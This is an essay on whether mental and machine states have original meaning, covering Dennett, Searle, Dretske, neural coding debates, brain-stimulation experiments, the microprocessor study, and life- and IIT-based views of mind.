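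Dennett uses a story about a robot to argue that human intentionality is derived too. Someone wants to see the 25th century, so she has herself frozen inside a machine that must look after her until 2401. While she is unconscious, it has to find energy, avoid danger and make deals with rival robots. It will form plans she never thought of, some of which may harm her. Those who say that machines have only derived intentionality must say the same of this robot. But according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, our bodies are survival machines for genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's aims are derived from its owner's, then ours are derived from natural selection, and a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

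Dennett says we predict what both people and machines will do by assuming that they have beliefs and aims and act sensibly on them. He calls this method the *intentional stance*. A chess player who knows nothing about a computer's program may still expect it to protect its queen. Where two interpretations predict equally well, Dennett denies that a deeper fact decides between them. Suppose a tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug. If nothing in their past use settles whether "glug" covers both gases, then in Dennett's view no fact makes them right or wrong to call acetylene glug.

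Dennett's talk of a stance we are free to adopt or not has attracted much criticism, some of which *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* calls intemperate. Searle objects that taking a stance towards something already requires beliefs about it. If those beliefs exist only because someone takes a stance towards the believer, the regress starts again. He also denies that natural selection can supply the missing purposes. Hearts really do pump blood, but in his view pumping is their *function* only because we value life and survival.

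Dennett can answer the point about the regress because he thinks our intentionality ultimately comes from natural selection, which represents nothing and affected our ancestors' brains long before anyone could take a stance. Millikan defines a heart's function only by what past hearts did and how this led to later hearts, without referring to values. Searle thought that definitions like this leave out the idea that a heart is *supposed* to pump, and with it any real standard of error. Teleosemantics needs such a standard, but perhaps only the modest one that biologists use when they say a kidney has failed.

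Dretske distinguishes functions that people assign from functions that a creature's states acquire as it learns. The vending machine has only the first kind, and moving it to Panama replaces one assignment with another. He told Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality through learning, but couldn't have it when it was first built. Dennett replied that if a few weeks of learning can give a state content, so can thousands of generations of selection. His example is a newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to or knowing why. He added that learning doesn't make content any more exact than selection does.

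*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) concludes that Dennett has not shown that human thoughts lack original intentionality. This seems right if "derived" means that an interpreter or a user supplies the meaning. Dennett traces our intentionality to natural selection, which is neither, so his own account makes it original by that definition. His argument is more effective against the belief that there is always an exact fact about what a thought means.

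### Does content do any work?

A gate in a chip switches because of the voltage at its input, and it would switch in the same way if the voltage stood for something else or for nothing. One can therefore object that content causes nothing in a computer. Searle similarly says that a program's 0s and 1s have no causal powers because they exist only in the eye of the beholder, and that the hardware does everything. By contrast, he thinks that when a person works through a long division, her conscious following of the rules helps to cause the result.

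But neurons respond to voltage too, and a neuron would fire at the same threshold whatever the spike was about. If this shows that content has no effect on what chips do, it shows the same about brains.

Dretske answered this in 1988 by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* makes something happen now, and a *structuring cause* explains why the trigger has that effect rather than another. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring. The structuring cause is an electrician's connecting the button to the bell last year. If he had connected it to a lamp, the same press would have turned on a light.

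Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, is sick from the poison, and afterwards turns away from monarchs. The sight of orange and black wings puts its brain in a state S, and S triggers the turn through ordinary electrical and chemical events. S has this effect because the jay's brain changed after the bad meal, and it changed in this way because S had occurred when a monarch was in front of the bird. So what S indicated is part of the structuring cause of the jay's behaviour, meaning the cause of S coming to trigger the turn. If the jay later turns away from a harmless paper copy, the same history gives us a reason to say it has made a mistake.

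Dretske didn't extend this to reflexes like the frog's. He accepted that selection explains why the frogs alive today are ones with this wiring, but denied that it explains why this particular frog has it, which its genes explain. What the state indicated in the frog's ancestors is therefore not the frog's own reason for snapping. This is why he kept the learning requirement for content that explains behaviour.

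Some people think this gives content too small a role. A swamp-jay with the same brain would turn away from monarchs just as quickly, even though S would have no history in that bird. Dretske can accept this, because the present wiring is enough to explain how each bird's muscles moved, and learning is needed to explain how the real jay came to have that wiring. But on his account, the content of S adds nothing to the movement at the moment it happens.

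In an ordinary chip, an engineer decided what the voltages would stand for and connected the gates to suit, and so is a structuring cause of what each gate does. The content that explains the wiring is in the engineer's thoughts. If a machine's connections changed because of what its own states had indicated, as the jay's did, Dretske's account would give those states a causal role of their own, even though every gate still switched in response to voltage.

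## Does the brain use the information that scientists read in it?

Dretske's account of the jay requires a state in its brain that used to occur when a monarch was in front of it. Neuroscientists look for such states by showing an animal different things while they record from its neurons. If a cell's firing varies with what they show, they often call this a "neural code" and say the cell encodes a direction, a sound's location or a place. This is only natural information, which tree rings have too. A scientist can use it to work out what the animal saw, but the animal's own brain may not use it.

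### A code for whom?

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) argues that talk of codes hides this difference. He says that what a neuron seems to encode depends partly on details of the experiment that its spikes carry no information about.

In *Neural coding*, a reply to his critics, Brette (2019) gives an example from hearing. A high-pitched sound from the left is louder in the left ear, and many mammals use this difference in loudness to locate the sound. Some neurons in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem, fire at a rate that steadily rises or falls with the difference, so physiologists said these neurons encode the difference. But the same neurons also respond to the sound's overall loudness, its mix of frequencies and the difference in its arrival time at the two ears.

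Suppose, to simplify, that a cell's firing rate r depends only on the difference d between the ears and the overall level L, both in decibels:

r = 2d + L/2

If an experimenter keeps the level L at 40, she can infer from 30 spikes a second that d is 5, so the sound is to one side. At a level of 60, the cell fires at the same rate when d is 0 and the sound is straight ahead. The experimenter knows the level because she set it, but the rest of the animal's brain can't get it from this cell.

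A second cell that responds more to sounds from the other side could remove the ambiguity. If its rate is −2d + L/2, subtracting it from the first cell's rate leaves 4d, whatever the sound level. Some of Brette's critics similarly say that the information lies in the responses of many cells together. He answers that it is the observer who notices how those responses are related. That is true when a scientist does the subtraction. But a third neuron that the first cell excites and the second inhibits would respond to the difference without any observer. If that neuron helped to turn the head towards the sound, the animal would be using the difference. So Brette's argument shows that a correlation isn't enough, but it doesn't show that brains never use one.

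Physiologists can also find a correlation in the wrong cells. Brette recounts that for decades they mistakenly recorded from interneurons in the lateral superior olive. They missed the main cells, which send signals to other areas and fire only briefly in response to a sound from the side, until Franken and colleagues found the error in 2018. Anyone could decode a sound's location from the interneurons' steady firing rates, but those signals weren't what the rest of the brain received.

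Brette argues in *What is computational neuroscience?* that a code gives information only to someone who can see both the stimulus and the neural activity and knows how they correspond. If something else had caused the same activity, the animal couldn't tell from the activity alone. He accepts that the coding metaphor can be useful close to the senses, where light or sound has to become an electrical signal. For example, it makes sense to ask how much of the light's pattern gets through the optic nerve. But he objects to extending the metaphor to perception and thought as a whole, as if the world were sending the brain messages.

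In *Codes, communication and cognition*, Harnad (2019) agrees with Brette that a code would need a homunculus if something in the head had to decode it, but thinks Brette is "preaching to the converted". Harnad sees the same gap here as in Searle's Chinese room, where nothing connects the symbols to the objects they are supposed to be about. He thinks this gap remains whether or not we call the signals a code.

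### Is the content only a gloss?

The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that brains compute, but she regards the content of their states as partly the scientist's contribution. Her main example is Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage finds edges by a calculation called the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

∇²(G * I)

Here I is the brightness at each point of the image, G * I is the same image slightly blurred to remove specks, and ∇² picks out places where the brightness changes abruptly. For a single row of points without blurring, one can calculate ∇² by adding the brightness of a point's two neighbours and subtracting twice its own. If the brightness runs 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the four inner points give 0, 40, −40, 0. The edge is where the result switches from positive to negative.

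According to Egan, the theory proper is the claim that part of the visual system carries out this calculation. Scientists who say that the result represents an edge are adding a *gloss*, which explains how the calculation helps an animal to see. The gloss has to fit what normally causes the state, but it also depends on what scientists want to explain. The same calculation would find a sudden change in a row of temperatures, and nobody would then say that the result represents the edge of an object.

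In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Michael Kirchhoff argues that neural representation and neural computation both belong to idealised models, and that we have no good reason to attribute either to the brain itself. His *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, on The Brains Blog, uses Egan's own example, a formula that treats brightness as continuous and free of noise, blurs over an infinite area, and assumes infinite precision. Neurons do none of these things, so he concludes that Egan confuses the model with the brain, and that she should give up realism about the vehicles of representation as well as their content.

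Egan replied that there is no such confusion. She said a model is true of its target if and only if the target has the properties the model describes. Kirchhoff accepts that science needs simplifications and that her model may be approximately true, but he doesn't think this is enough for realism.

His argument seems to prove too much, because astronomers calculate orbits by treating planets as points, and planets really do orbit the Sun. Kirchhoff considers a similar objection in The Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, where he grants that no actual computer can carry out the exact calculation either. He doesn't conclude that computers don't compute, since they can approximate the calculation as closely as anyone likes. But if an approximation is good enough for a computer, the idealisations can't rule out that neurons compute too. Kirchhoff's stronger point is that a successful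 model isn't by itself evidence that the brain works in the same way, so we need other evidence of what the brain does with its signals.

### Who reads the map?

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin raise a related worry about *cognitive maps*, which many neuroscientists think guide animals from place to place. The main evidence comes from place cells in the hippocampus. A place cell fires whenever the animal enters a particular part of an enclosure, from any direction, with the lights on or off. By recording from enough of these cells, a researcher can work out where a rat is.

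Guest and Martin's *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?* takes its title from Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't list a cake, even a small one, among its ingredients. People learn from a paper map by reading it, and a theory of the mind should explain that ability. A theory that a rat finds its way using a map in its head therefore has to explain who or what reads the map. Otherwise, it assumes a homunculus that can already read maps. Guest and Martin think scientists often supply the missing reader themselves without noticing, because they are the ones who match recordings of the rat's brain to places in the maze.

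They also deny that place cells explain how animals navigate. A cell's firing in one corner of the maze needs explaining, as does the rat's ability to get home, and calling the cells a map explains neither. A real explanation would cover how the brain connects points on the map to things the animal can perceive and how it plans a route.

This is a fair complaint about many uses of the word "map", but the objection about the reader depends on how closely place cells resemble a paper map. A place cell could affect other cells that move the legs without anything having to understand its signal. Researchers can't find out whether place cells do affect behaviour in this way just by recording from them.

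### From "can be decoded" to "is used"

People can read a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of its age. If we painted an extra ring on a tree stump, a forester would get the tree's age wrong. But if we could paint a ring inside a living tree, it wouldn't grow like a tree that was a year older.

Researchers can test a brain in the same way. Suppose a group of cells normally fires when condition C is present. They make those cells fire when C is absent and see whether the animal behaves as if C were present. If it does, that is evidence that its brain uses the cells' activity as a sign of C.

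To show that the brain uses the information scientists read in some cells, an experiment that alters those cells has to change behaviour in the particular way that the supposed content predicts. Stimulating cells with a different content should have a different effect. Heart cells show why an effect on behaviour isn't enough. An animal's heart beats faster when it runs faster, so one could decode its speed from its heart cells. Stopping those cells would change how the animal ran, but not by making it misjudge its speed.

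### Monkeys that saw the wrong direction

In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome published an experiment of this kind on an area of the monkey's visual cortex called MT. Most cells in MT fire fastest for motion in one direction, and cells tuned to the same direction sit close together. The monkeys watched a cloud of flickering dots in which only some moved consistently, either in the direction that the cells near an electrode were tuned to or in the opposite one. They reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and the researchers rewarded correct answers. On half the trials, chosen at random, the researchers passed a weak current through the electrode while the monkey watched the dots.

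Extra firing in MT cells that prefer upward motion should make the monkey answer "up" more often if the brain uses their activity to judge direction, and should have no effect on its answer if the cells merely happen to fire when things move up. In a fuller report in 1992, the researchers described 139 experiments. The current had a statistically significant effect in 89, and in 86 of those the monkey chose the cells' preferred direction more often. If the current had merely disturbed the monkeys, about half of the 89 effects should have been in the opposite direction.

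The monkeys earned rewards for correctly reporting which way the dots moved. A monkey that answered "up" because of the current from the electrode, when the dots were moving down, got no reward. This makes it natural to say that the monkey made a mistake, and not just that its behaviour changed.

### Memories and places in mice

In 2013, Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues tested memory cells in mice genetically modified so that recently active neurons became sensitive to light. A drug in the food switched this labelling off. A mouse first explored box A without the drug, so the cells in its hippocampus that were active there were labelled. The researchers then put the drug back in its food and gave it electric shocks to its feet in a different box, B, while shining light on the labelled cells through an optical fibre.

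If these cells carry a memory of box A, the mice should connect the shocks with A, where nothing bad had happened to them. Mice freeze when they are frightened, and these mice froze more than control mice did when the researchers put them back in A. They didn't freeze more in a third box that they had never seen, so the light had not made them more fearful in general.

This worked when the labelled cells were in the dentate gyrus. It didn't work with cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, although these had also been active in box A. One possible reason is that the groups of cells active in different boxes overlap more in CA1. So knowing that cells fire when a mouse is in a certain place isn't always enough to predict their effect.

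In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues at University College London tested place cells more directly. They trained mice to run along a virtual corridor and lick a spout at one location for a reward. Using a microscope that could both record from individual cells and activate them with light, they found place cells that fired at the reward location. When they activated a small number of these cells while the mouse was elsewhere in the corridor, the mouse licked more, as if it had reached the reward.

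This partly answers Guest and Martin's question about the reader. Activity in place cells affects what a mouse does next, even if no scientist reads it. But the experiment doesn't explain how a mouse plans a route. It also leaves some doubt about what the activity stands for, because the mouse would be expected to lick whether it meant "this is the reward location" or "there is something to drink here."

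People can describe how an intervention affects their experience. In 2025 James Fong and colleagues described a system that aims laser light at individual cone cells in a person's retina. Humans normally have three types of cone, and any light that activates the middle type, M, also activates at least one of the others. The researchers mapped each person's cones and aimed only at the M cones. Five people saw a blue-green more saturated than any natural colour, and had to add white to it before it matched the closest pure light. When the researchers deliberately aimed the laser inaccurately, the extra saturation disappeared. This is strong evidence that the visual system uses the balance between cone types, although it concerns the retina, where Brette objects least to talk of codes.

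### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Nobody knows in advance what a brain's cells contribute, so it is hard to check whether neuroscientists' methods give the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods on something engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. Other researchers had photographed its circuits and built a simulation that could run old video games and show the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip's activity and damaged parts of it while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

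They first removed transistors one at a time, as a neurologist might study patients with small injuries. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that mattered to some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two bits, which one game happened to need while it was starting up and another didn't. Someone who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude from the results that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

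Recording gave equally misleading results. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and compared the spikes with the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen. A few transistors seemed to be tuned to a certain brightness, much as MT cells are tuned to a direction of motion. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they showed was directly involved in setting the brightness. The apparent tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

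Other methods found a mixture of truth and error:

| Method | What it found | How it compares with the chip's design |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including ones that store bits | There is only one physical type |
| Average activity in small regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | By-products of the computation that explain little about it |
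| Testing whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | True, but in Pitfall it missed the effect in the other direction |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Real signals, but they don't explain how the chip processes instructions |

None of the methods recovered the cycle of fetching and executing instructions that engineering students learn about. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. She discovers that the video card is necessary for the display, but learns almost nothing about how a video card works.

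Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly from chips to brains. A brain is far less uniform than their chip, its signals are partly random, and undamaged regions can sometimes take over from damaged ones. They also studied only the start of each game, when the chip was doing many things at once. A program that made it repeat a single operation might have produced more meaningful results. Still, they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain.

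Removing a transistor is an intervention too, but it counts little against the test described above, because removing a part and seeing what stops is a much weaker test than putting it into a chosen state and predicting a specific result. Owners of home computers in the 1980s put parts into chosen states when they cheated at games. If the number of lives was stored at a certain memory address, a player could change the byte there from 3 to 9 and get six extra lives. Changing a byte that merely tended to be 3 at the start of a game would not have had this effect. Researchers now use similar interventions on language models, changing the activity inside a model to see whether its output changes as they predict.

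### What does a successful intervention establish?

The experiments on monkeys and mice support the conclusion that brain cells' effect on an animal's behavior doesn't depend on how an observer interprets their activity. If a scientist had mistaken upward-preferring MT cells for downward-preferring ones, the current would still have made the monkey answer "up", and the scientist's prediction would have been wrong.

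It is less clear that the experiments show what the cells' activity is about. Further experiments can rule out some interpretations. For example, researchers could train a monkey to look left when it sees upward motion. If stimulating the same cells then made it look left, their activity couldn't just be a command to look up. But stimulating a frog's insect-detecting cells wouldn't settle whether they stand for flies or for frog food, since the frog would snap either way. We need something else to settle that, such as the history that teleosemantics relies on.

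Brette has a different objection to relying on interventions. He imagines an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. Those who arrive early always find a space, and any latecomer who starts to arrive earlier will find one too. Observation and intervention are therefore both evidence that arriving early causes people to find a space. The boss concludes that everyone should get up earlier, but when they all do, two of them still have nowhere to park. Brette thinks changing one group of cells while the rest of the brain stays the same can mislead us in the same way about how the whole system works.

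In *Codes, Functions, and Causes* (2019), David Barack and Andrew Jaegle reply that a system can contain circular causes even if the relations between pairs of its parts are simple. Brette answers with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two would turn together, but all three jam. He is right that we can't understand a brain by adding up results about single groups of cells. But we can know that a particular employee got a space because she came early without understanding the whole car park, and the claim about the monkey's choices is similarly modest.

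The cheat with the extra lives is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use these experiments to show original intentionality. The byte passes the test as well as the MT cells do, since the program uses it to decide when the game is over. Yet most people would say that the byte stands for lives only because a programmer wrote the game that way. Passing the test shows that a system uses a state, but not whether the state's content is original or derived. To argue that the monkey's case is different, one has to point to where the use came from, since a programmer decided what the byte would do but nobody decided what the MT cells would do.

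Egan can accept all of these results. She can say that the current changed a real vehicle with real effects, and that "upward motion" is a convenient label for cells that normally fire when something moves up and normally lead to certain choices. Knowing what normally makes the cells fire and which choices normally follow is enough to predict what the monkey will do, without mentioning content. But this leaves out the fact that the monkey's answer was wrong. Egan can count that as part of the gloss too, since the experimenters decided which answers to reward. That reply fits this task, but it is harder to make about a wild monkey that misjudges which way a branch is swinging and falls.

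## Does meaning depend on what a system is made of?

The monkey in the motion experiments has a different history from a computer running a game, and it is also alive. Several philosophers and scientists think that life, or some other physical difference between brains and computers, explains why brains have minds and computers don't.

Many of them are writing about consciousness, so their arguments apply to meaning only with an extra premise. Searle supplied one when he claimed that a state has content only if it is conscious or could become so. There is some evidence against this. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when urged to guess, they can point to an object there much more accurately than chance. Something in their brains seems to be about the object's position. Searle could reply that this process only guides the hand,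 as a reflex might. Anyone who rejects his premise can accept that computers aren't conscious and still ask whether their states mean anything.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle argued that a machine could think only if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's. He compared intentionality with photosynthesis, which depends on particular chemistry. A simulation of a leaf can predict how much sugar the leaf will make without making any, and a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. Searle argued that simulating understanding or pain likewise does not produce it.

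However, some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 really adds them. Seth accepts this for computation and for some kinds of intelligence, since he allows that computers play a version of chess. He thinks we can be sure that a simulation is the real thing only if computation is enough for that thing. It isn't enough for rain, which requires water. Some people reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person, but Seth points out that this assumes a simulated person could feel anything. We therefore can't tell from the comparison with storms whether meaning is more like rain or addition.

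Suppose a program simulates a frog, a pond and some flies. The state that makes the simulated frog snap is connected only to other states of the computer. Now suppose the same program receives its input from a camera and controls a mechanical tongue that catches real flies. Nothing in the simulated brain has changed, but its states now respond to real flies and help to catch them. Whether those states are about flies may depend less on what the computer is made of than on how it is connected to the flies.

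Lerchner thinks such connections make no difference, and calls the opposite view the "transduction fallacy". As *From Maps to Metabolism* explains his argument, a sensor turns light into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into numbers on a scale set by an engineer, and the program works only on the numbers. Lerchner concludes that the program is as cut off from the world as the man in the Chinese Room. But a frog's brain also receives converted signals, in the form of spikes that the eye produces in response to light. If conversion cut the program off from the world, it would cut the frog off too. Lerchner can still say that an engineer set the program's scale and nobody set the frog's, but that is a difference in history rather than in material.

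Bishop and Nasuto propose a stricter test, under which a system has a property such as consciousness only if it *is* the relevant physical process, and otherwise is just a simulation. This test gives the right result for storms, but we can't apply it to minds until we know which process is relevant. An artificial heart works quite differently from a living one but still pumps blood. Bishop and Nasuto accept that different processes might constitute consciousness in different systems, so they have to say what these processes have in common. They answer that all of them belong to systems that maintain themselves.

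### When a state is wrong for the system itself

A living cell has to keep taking in energy and rebuilding its parts, or it decays. The American theorist Mark Bickhard uses this to explain how a state can be right or wrong without an interpreter. On his account, which *From Maps to Metabolism* adopts, a representation is an organism's anticipation of further interactions with its surroundings. It is correct if acting on it helps the organism maintain itself, and incorrect otherwise. Bickhard rejects the idea that a representation is an inner code for something outside, because nothing about a code determines whether someone has applied it correctly.

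For example, a bacterium that swims towards sugar may also swim towards an artificial sweetener that it can't digest. It then uses energy and gains none, which is bad for it whether or not a biologist is watching. The error doesn't depend on the bacterium's ancestors either. An exact copy formed by chance in a swamp would be harmed in the same way. Bickhard's account allows the copy's states to be wrong from the start, whereas teleosemantics gives them no content.

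In 2011 Nasuto and Bishop made a related argument against what they call "tin-can robotics". They say that food matters to a hungry mouse in a way it can't matter to a robot, because the mouse has to eat to survive. Adding sensors doesn't change this, they argue, because the robot's controller would still only turn inputs into outputs, and the robot's continued existence wouldn't matter to it. They apply this argument to both meaning and consciousness.

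Survival is a poor guide to truth, though. A walker who believes that every mushroom in a wood is poisonous will never die from eating one there, so her false belief helps to keep her alive. Many true beliefs, such as one about the number of Jupiter's moons, never help anyone to survive. The frog and the crow are also as much a problem for Bickhard as for Millikan.

Bickhard could answer that the walker's belief is false because she anticipates that any mushroom in the wood would make her ill, and some wouldn't. But a robot vacuum cleaner can also anticipate a clear path and run into a chair. If a failed anticipation is enough to count as a mistake, a system doesn't need a metabolism to make one. If survival also has to be at stake, Bickhard needs to explain why the robot's failed anticipation isn't a mistake.

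Nasuto and his colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by a network of living rat neurons growing on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent commands back, but the robot showed no sign of understanding or of aims of its own. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. They may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because the culture also lacked most of a rat's brain and everything a rat learns. Either of these gaps could explain the result.

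### Prediction and staying alive

Seth defends *biological naturalism*, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His argument starts from *predictive processing*, a family of theories according to which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Perception is the brain's best guess about what causes these signals. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, but here a prediction can serve as a target. If the body is colder than predicted, shivering can remove the error by warming it.

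Seth connects this with staying alive through the *free energy principle*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Let p(s) be the probability that an organism's internal model gives to a sensory signal s. The signal's *surprisal*, in bits, is −log₂ p(s). If the model gives a probability of ½ to a body temperature near 37 degrees and 1 in 100 to one near 41 degrees, the first has a surprisal of 1 bit and the second about 6.6 bits. Living things have to stay in the narrow range of states that their models make probable. Surprisal is hard to calculate directly, but a quantity called variational free energy, F, is never smaller:

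F ≥ −log₂ p(s)

An organism can keep its surprisal low by reducing its free energy, F. Seth argues that perception and metabolism are both ways of doing this, and that experience is therefore continuous with the way cells keep themselves alive. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute the free energy principle's larger claims.

Prediction doesn't fully explain misrepresentation, even though predictions can be wrong. A perfect decoy would send the duck exactly the signals its brain predicted, so the duck would be mistaken without any prediction error. Computers can also calculate prediction errors, so prediction alone doesn't distinguish living things from machines. Seth aims to explain experience, especially moods and emotions, and treats intelligence as a separate question. He addresses meaning only in a footnote, which suggests that genuine understanding might require a body whether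 or not consciousness does.

### Are concepts made of experience?

Lerchner links meaning to consciousness more directly, claiming that experience physically makes up a concept. On this view, a system without experiences can't have concepts. If a computer has no experiences, it can contain only symbols that stand for people's concepts. If he is right, we can't ask what a machine's states mean to it until we know whether it is conscious.

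Colour is the best case for Lerchner, since someone who has never seen red seems to lack part of the concept. But a person blind from birth can still know that ripe tomatoes are red, or wrongly believe that a certain bus is red. People also have the concept of an electron, though nobody has experienced one. Lerchner can say that people build such concepts from other experiences, such as reading about tomatoes or looking at the traces that electrons leave. This may be how people acquire their concepts, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to have one.

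### Information that belongs to the system

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, locates the difference in how a system's physical parts affect one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory requires physical integration, not just functional integration. Searle objected that information exists only relative to an observer. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch replied that by information they mean "differences that make a difference" to the system itself, not Shannon's kind of information. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) quotes their reply.

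In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain how to look for such differences. A researcher puts a system's units into every possible state and records how likely each next state is. The researcher then finds the division into parts that loses the least, and calculates how much the whole specifies about its own causes and effects beyond what the separate parts specify. According to the theory, the set of units with the highest score counts as a conscious whole, and the structure of its causes and effects determines what its experience is like.

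Two lamps can illustrate the idea with a much simpler calculation than the theory's own formula. At each step, each lamp takes on the state the other one had. If someone sets both lamps at random, their present state gives 2 bits of information about their next state. If random signals then replace the ones between the lamps, neither lamp's present state gives any information about its own next state. The parts therefore give 0 bits, and the whole gives 2 bits more than the parts. If each lamp instead keeps its own state, the whole gives 2 bits and the parts give 1 bit each, so the whole gives no more than the parts combined.

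A computer can simulate the first pair of lamps with two memory cells, *a* and *b*. The processor copies *a* into a register, copies *b* into *a*, and then copies the register into *b*. The cells now hold what the lamps would show. But cell *a* never acts on cell *b* directly. Most of the time each cell keeps its own state, like the lamps in the second pair, and a different program would connect the same cells differently.

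Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the full version of IIT to pairs of small systems made of two-state units. One system in each pair was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other and was functionally equivalent to it. According to IIT, the two systems did not have the same experience, whichever function the computer simulated. The researchers conclude that a computer could copy a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating every neuron, without copying the person's experience. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) predicts that a physical computer would divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs.

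IIT allows large units that update slowly, but Marshall and colleagues explain that a group of parts counts as a unit only if it has integrated causes and effects of its own. The simulation therefore can't be made conscious just by grouping many transistors over many clock steps and calling each group one simulated unit.

The result depends on IIT, which Seth describes as the focus of intense controversy. It is also about consciousness and would be hard to extend to meaning. IIT covers only causes and effects within a system, so it has to give the same account of a system that lives with water and an exact copy that lives with twater. If one has thoughts about water and the other about twater, IIT can't explain the difference. For the same reason, it doesn't explain how a state could be wrong about something outside the system.

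### Replacing neurons one by one

Chalmers argued in the 1990s that a woman would stay conscious if surgeons replaced her brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that responded to every possible input as the old cells did. Her behaviour would never change. It seems unlikely that replacing one cell would end her experience, and strange that her experience would fade while she went on describing it just as before.

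The philosopher Ned Block replies that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on living cells, her experience would change during the operation, possibly without her noticing. Others doubt that anyone could make the replacement parts. For example, a silicon part might have to detect nitric oxide in an unworkable number of places to respond to the gas as neurons do. Rosa Cao argues that evolution has tied mental functions to the brain's chemistry in so many ways that silicon probably couldn't perform them.

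These replies are less damaging if the story is about meaning. Suppose the woman believes that it is raining. Halfway through the operation she still reaches for her umbrella, and changes her mind if she sees that the noise she heard came from a garden sprinkler. Her belief is still connected to rain and to what she has learned about it. A living neuron replaces most of its molecules over time, and nobody thinks this makes beliefs lose their content. Someone who thinks her belief stops being about rain has to explain what the silicon parts fail to do. The practical difficulties might prevent the operation, but they don't show that a successful one would change what she thinks about.

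According to IIT, the answer depends on how the parts affect one another. *What we are is more than what we do* says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. So the woman could remain conscious if the silicon parts affected one another as her neurons had. If the surgeons then moved everything onto one ordinary computer, she would behave the same but lose consciousness. Murray Shanahan used neuron replacement to argue against IIT for this kind of reason in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He discusses two systems, described by Tononi and Koch, that have the same function. One has some integrated information, and the other, in which signals only travel forward, has none.

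If only behaviour mattered, the surgeons could replace the whole brain with a set of spreadsheets. Pelczar describes this version of Block's "Blockhead" in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. A computer looks up the current signals from the senses in the first column, sends the body the command in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. The spreadsheets would be impossibly large. Even if the senses sent just one of ten possible signals each second, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible sequences in a minute. Pelczar thinks a system with the same inputs and outputs as a brain has the same mind, although he argues separately for thought and for consciousness.

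Most people who think a silicon brain could have a mind don't go that far. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, explain what goes wrong if we look only at inputs and outputs. Let δ\*(x, w) be the state a system reaches if it starts in state x and receives the inputs w, and let o be the output in that state. Their earlier theory treated states x and y as the same if, for every possible sequence w,

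o(δ\*(x, w)) = o(δ\*(y, w))

By this test, a table of answers has the same structure as a brain that works them out, and a device that always outputs 0 has the same structure as Chalmers's prime tester. Under their new theory, having the same structure also depends on what happens inside the system when someone changes one of its internal states, so a simulated brain has to reproduce the relevant internal organisation too.

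### Would a self-maintaining machine qualify?

Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious has to name the organisation it lacks, though they don't claim that it is conscious. Their demand is fair, and Searle doesn't meet it, because he never says which of the brain's causal powers matters. Carbon itself is unlikely to be what matters. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, note that a silicon copy of a human being would breathe out sand in an atmosphere like ours. They suggest that defenders of the biological view may simply regard carbon as a better building material.

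The property Bishop and Nasuto name comes from the biologist Robert Rosen, who held that in a living system, the activity of the whole produces and maintains every part. A cell's enzymes, for example, help to make its other parts, including more enzymes. Rosen's student Aloisius Louie developed a mathematical proof that a network either has this closed organisation or lacks it, so Bishop and Nasuto deny that engineers could reach it by gradually adding components. But even if the proof is correct and applies to real cells, it shows only that living systems are a distinct class, not that meaning is confined to that class.

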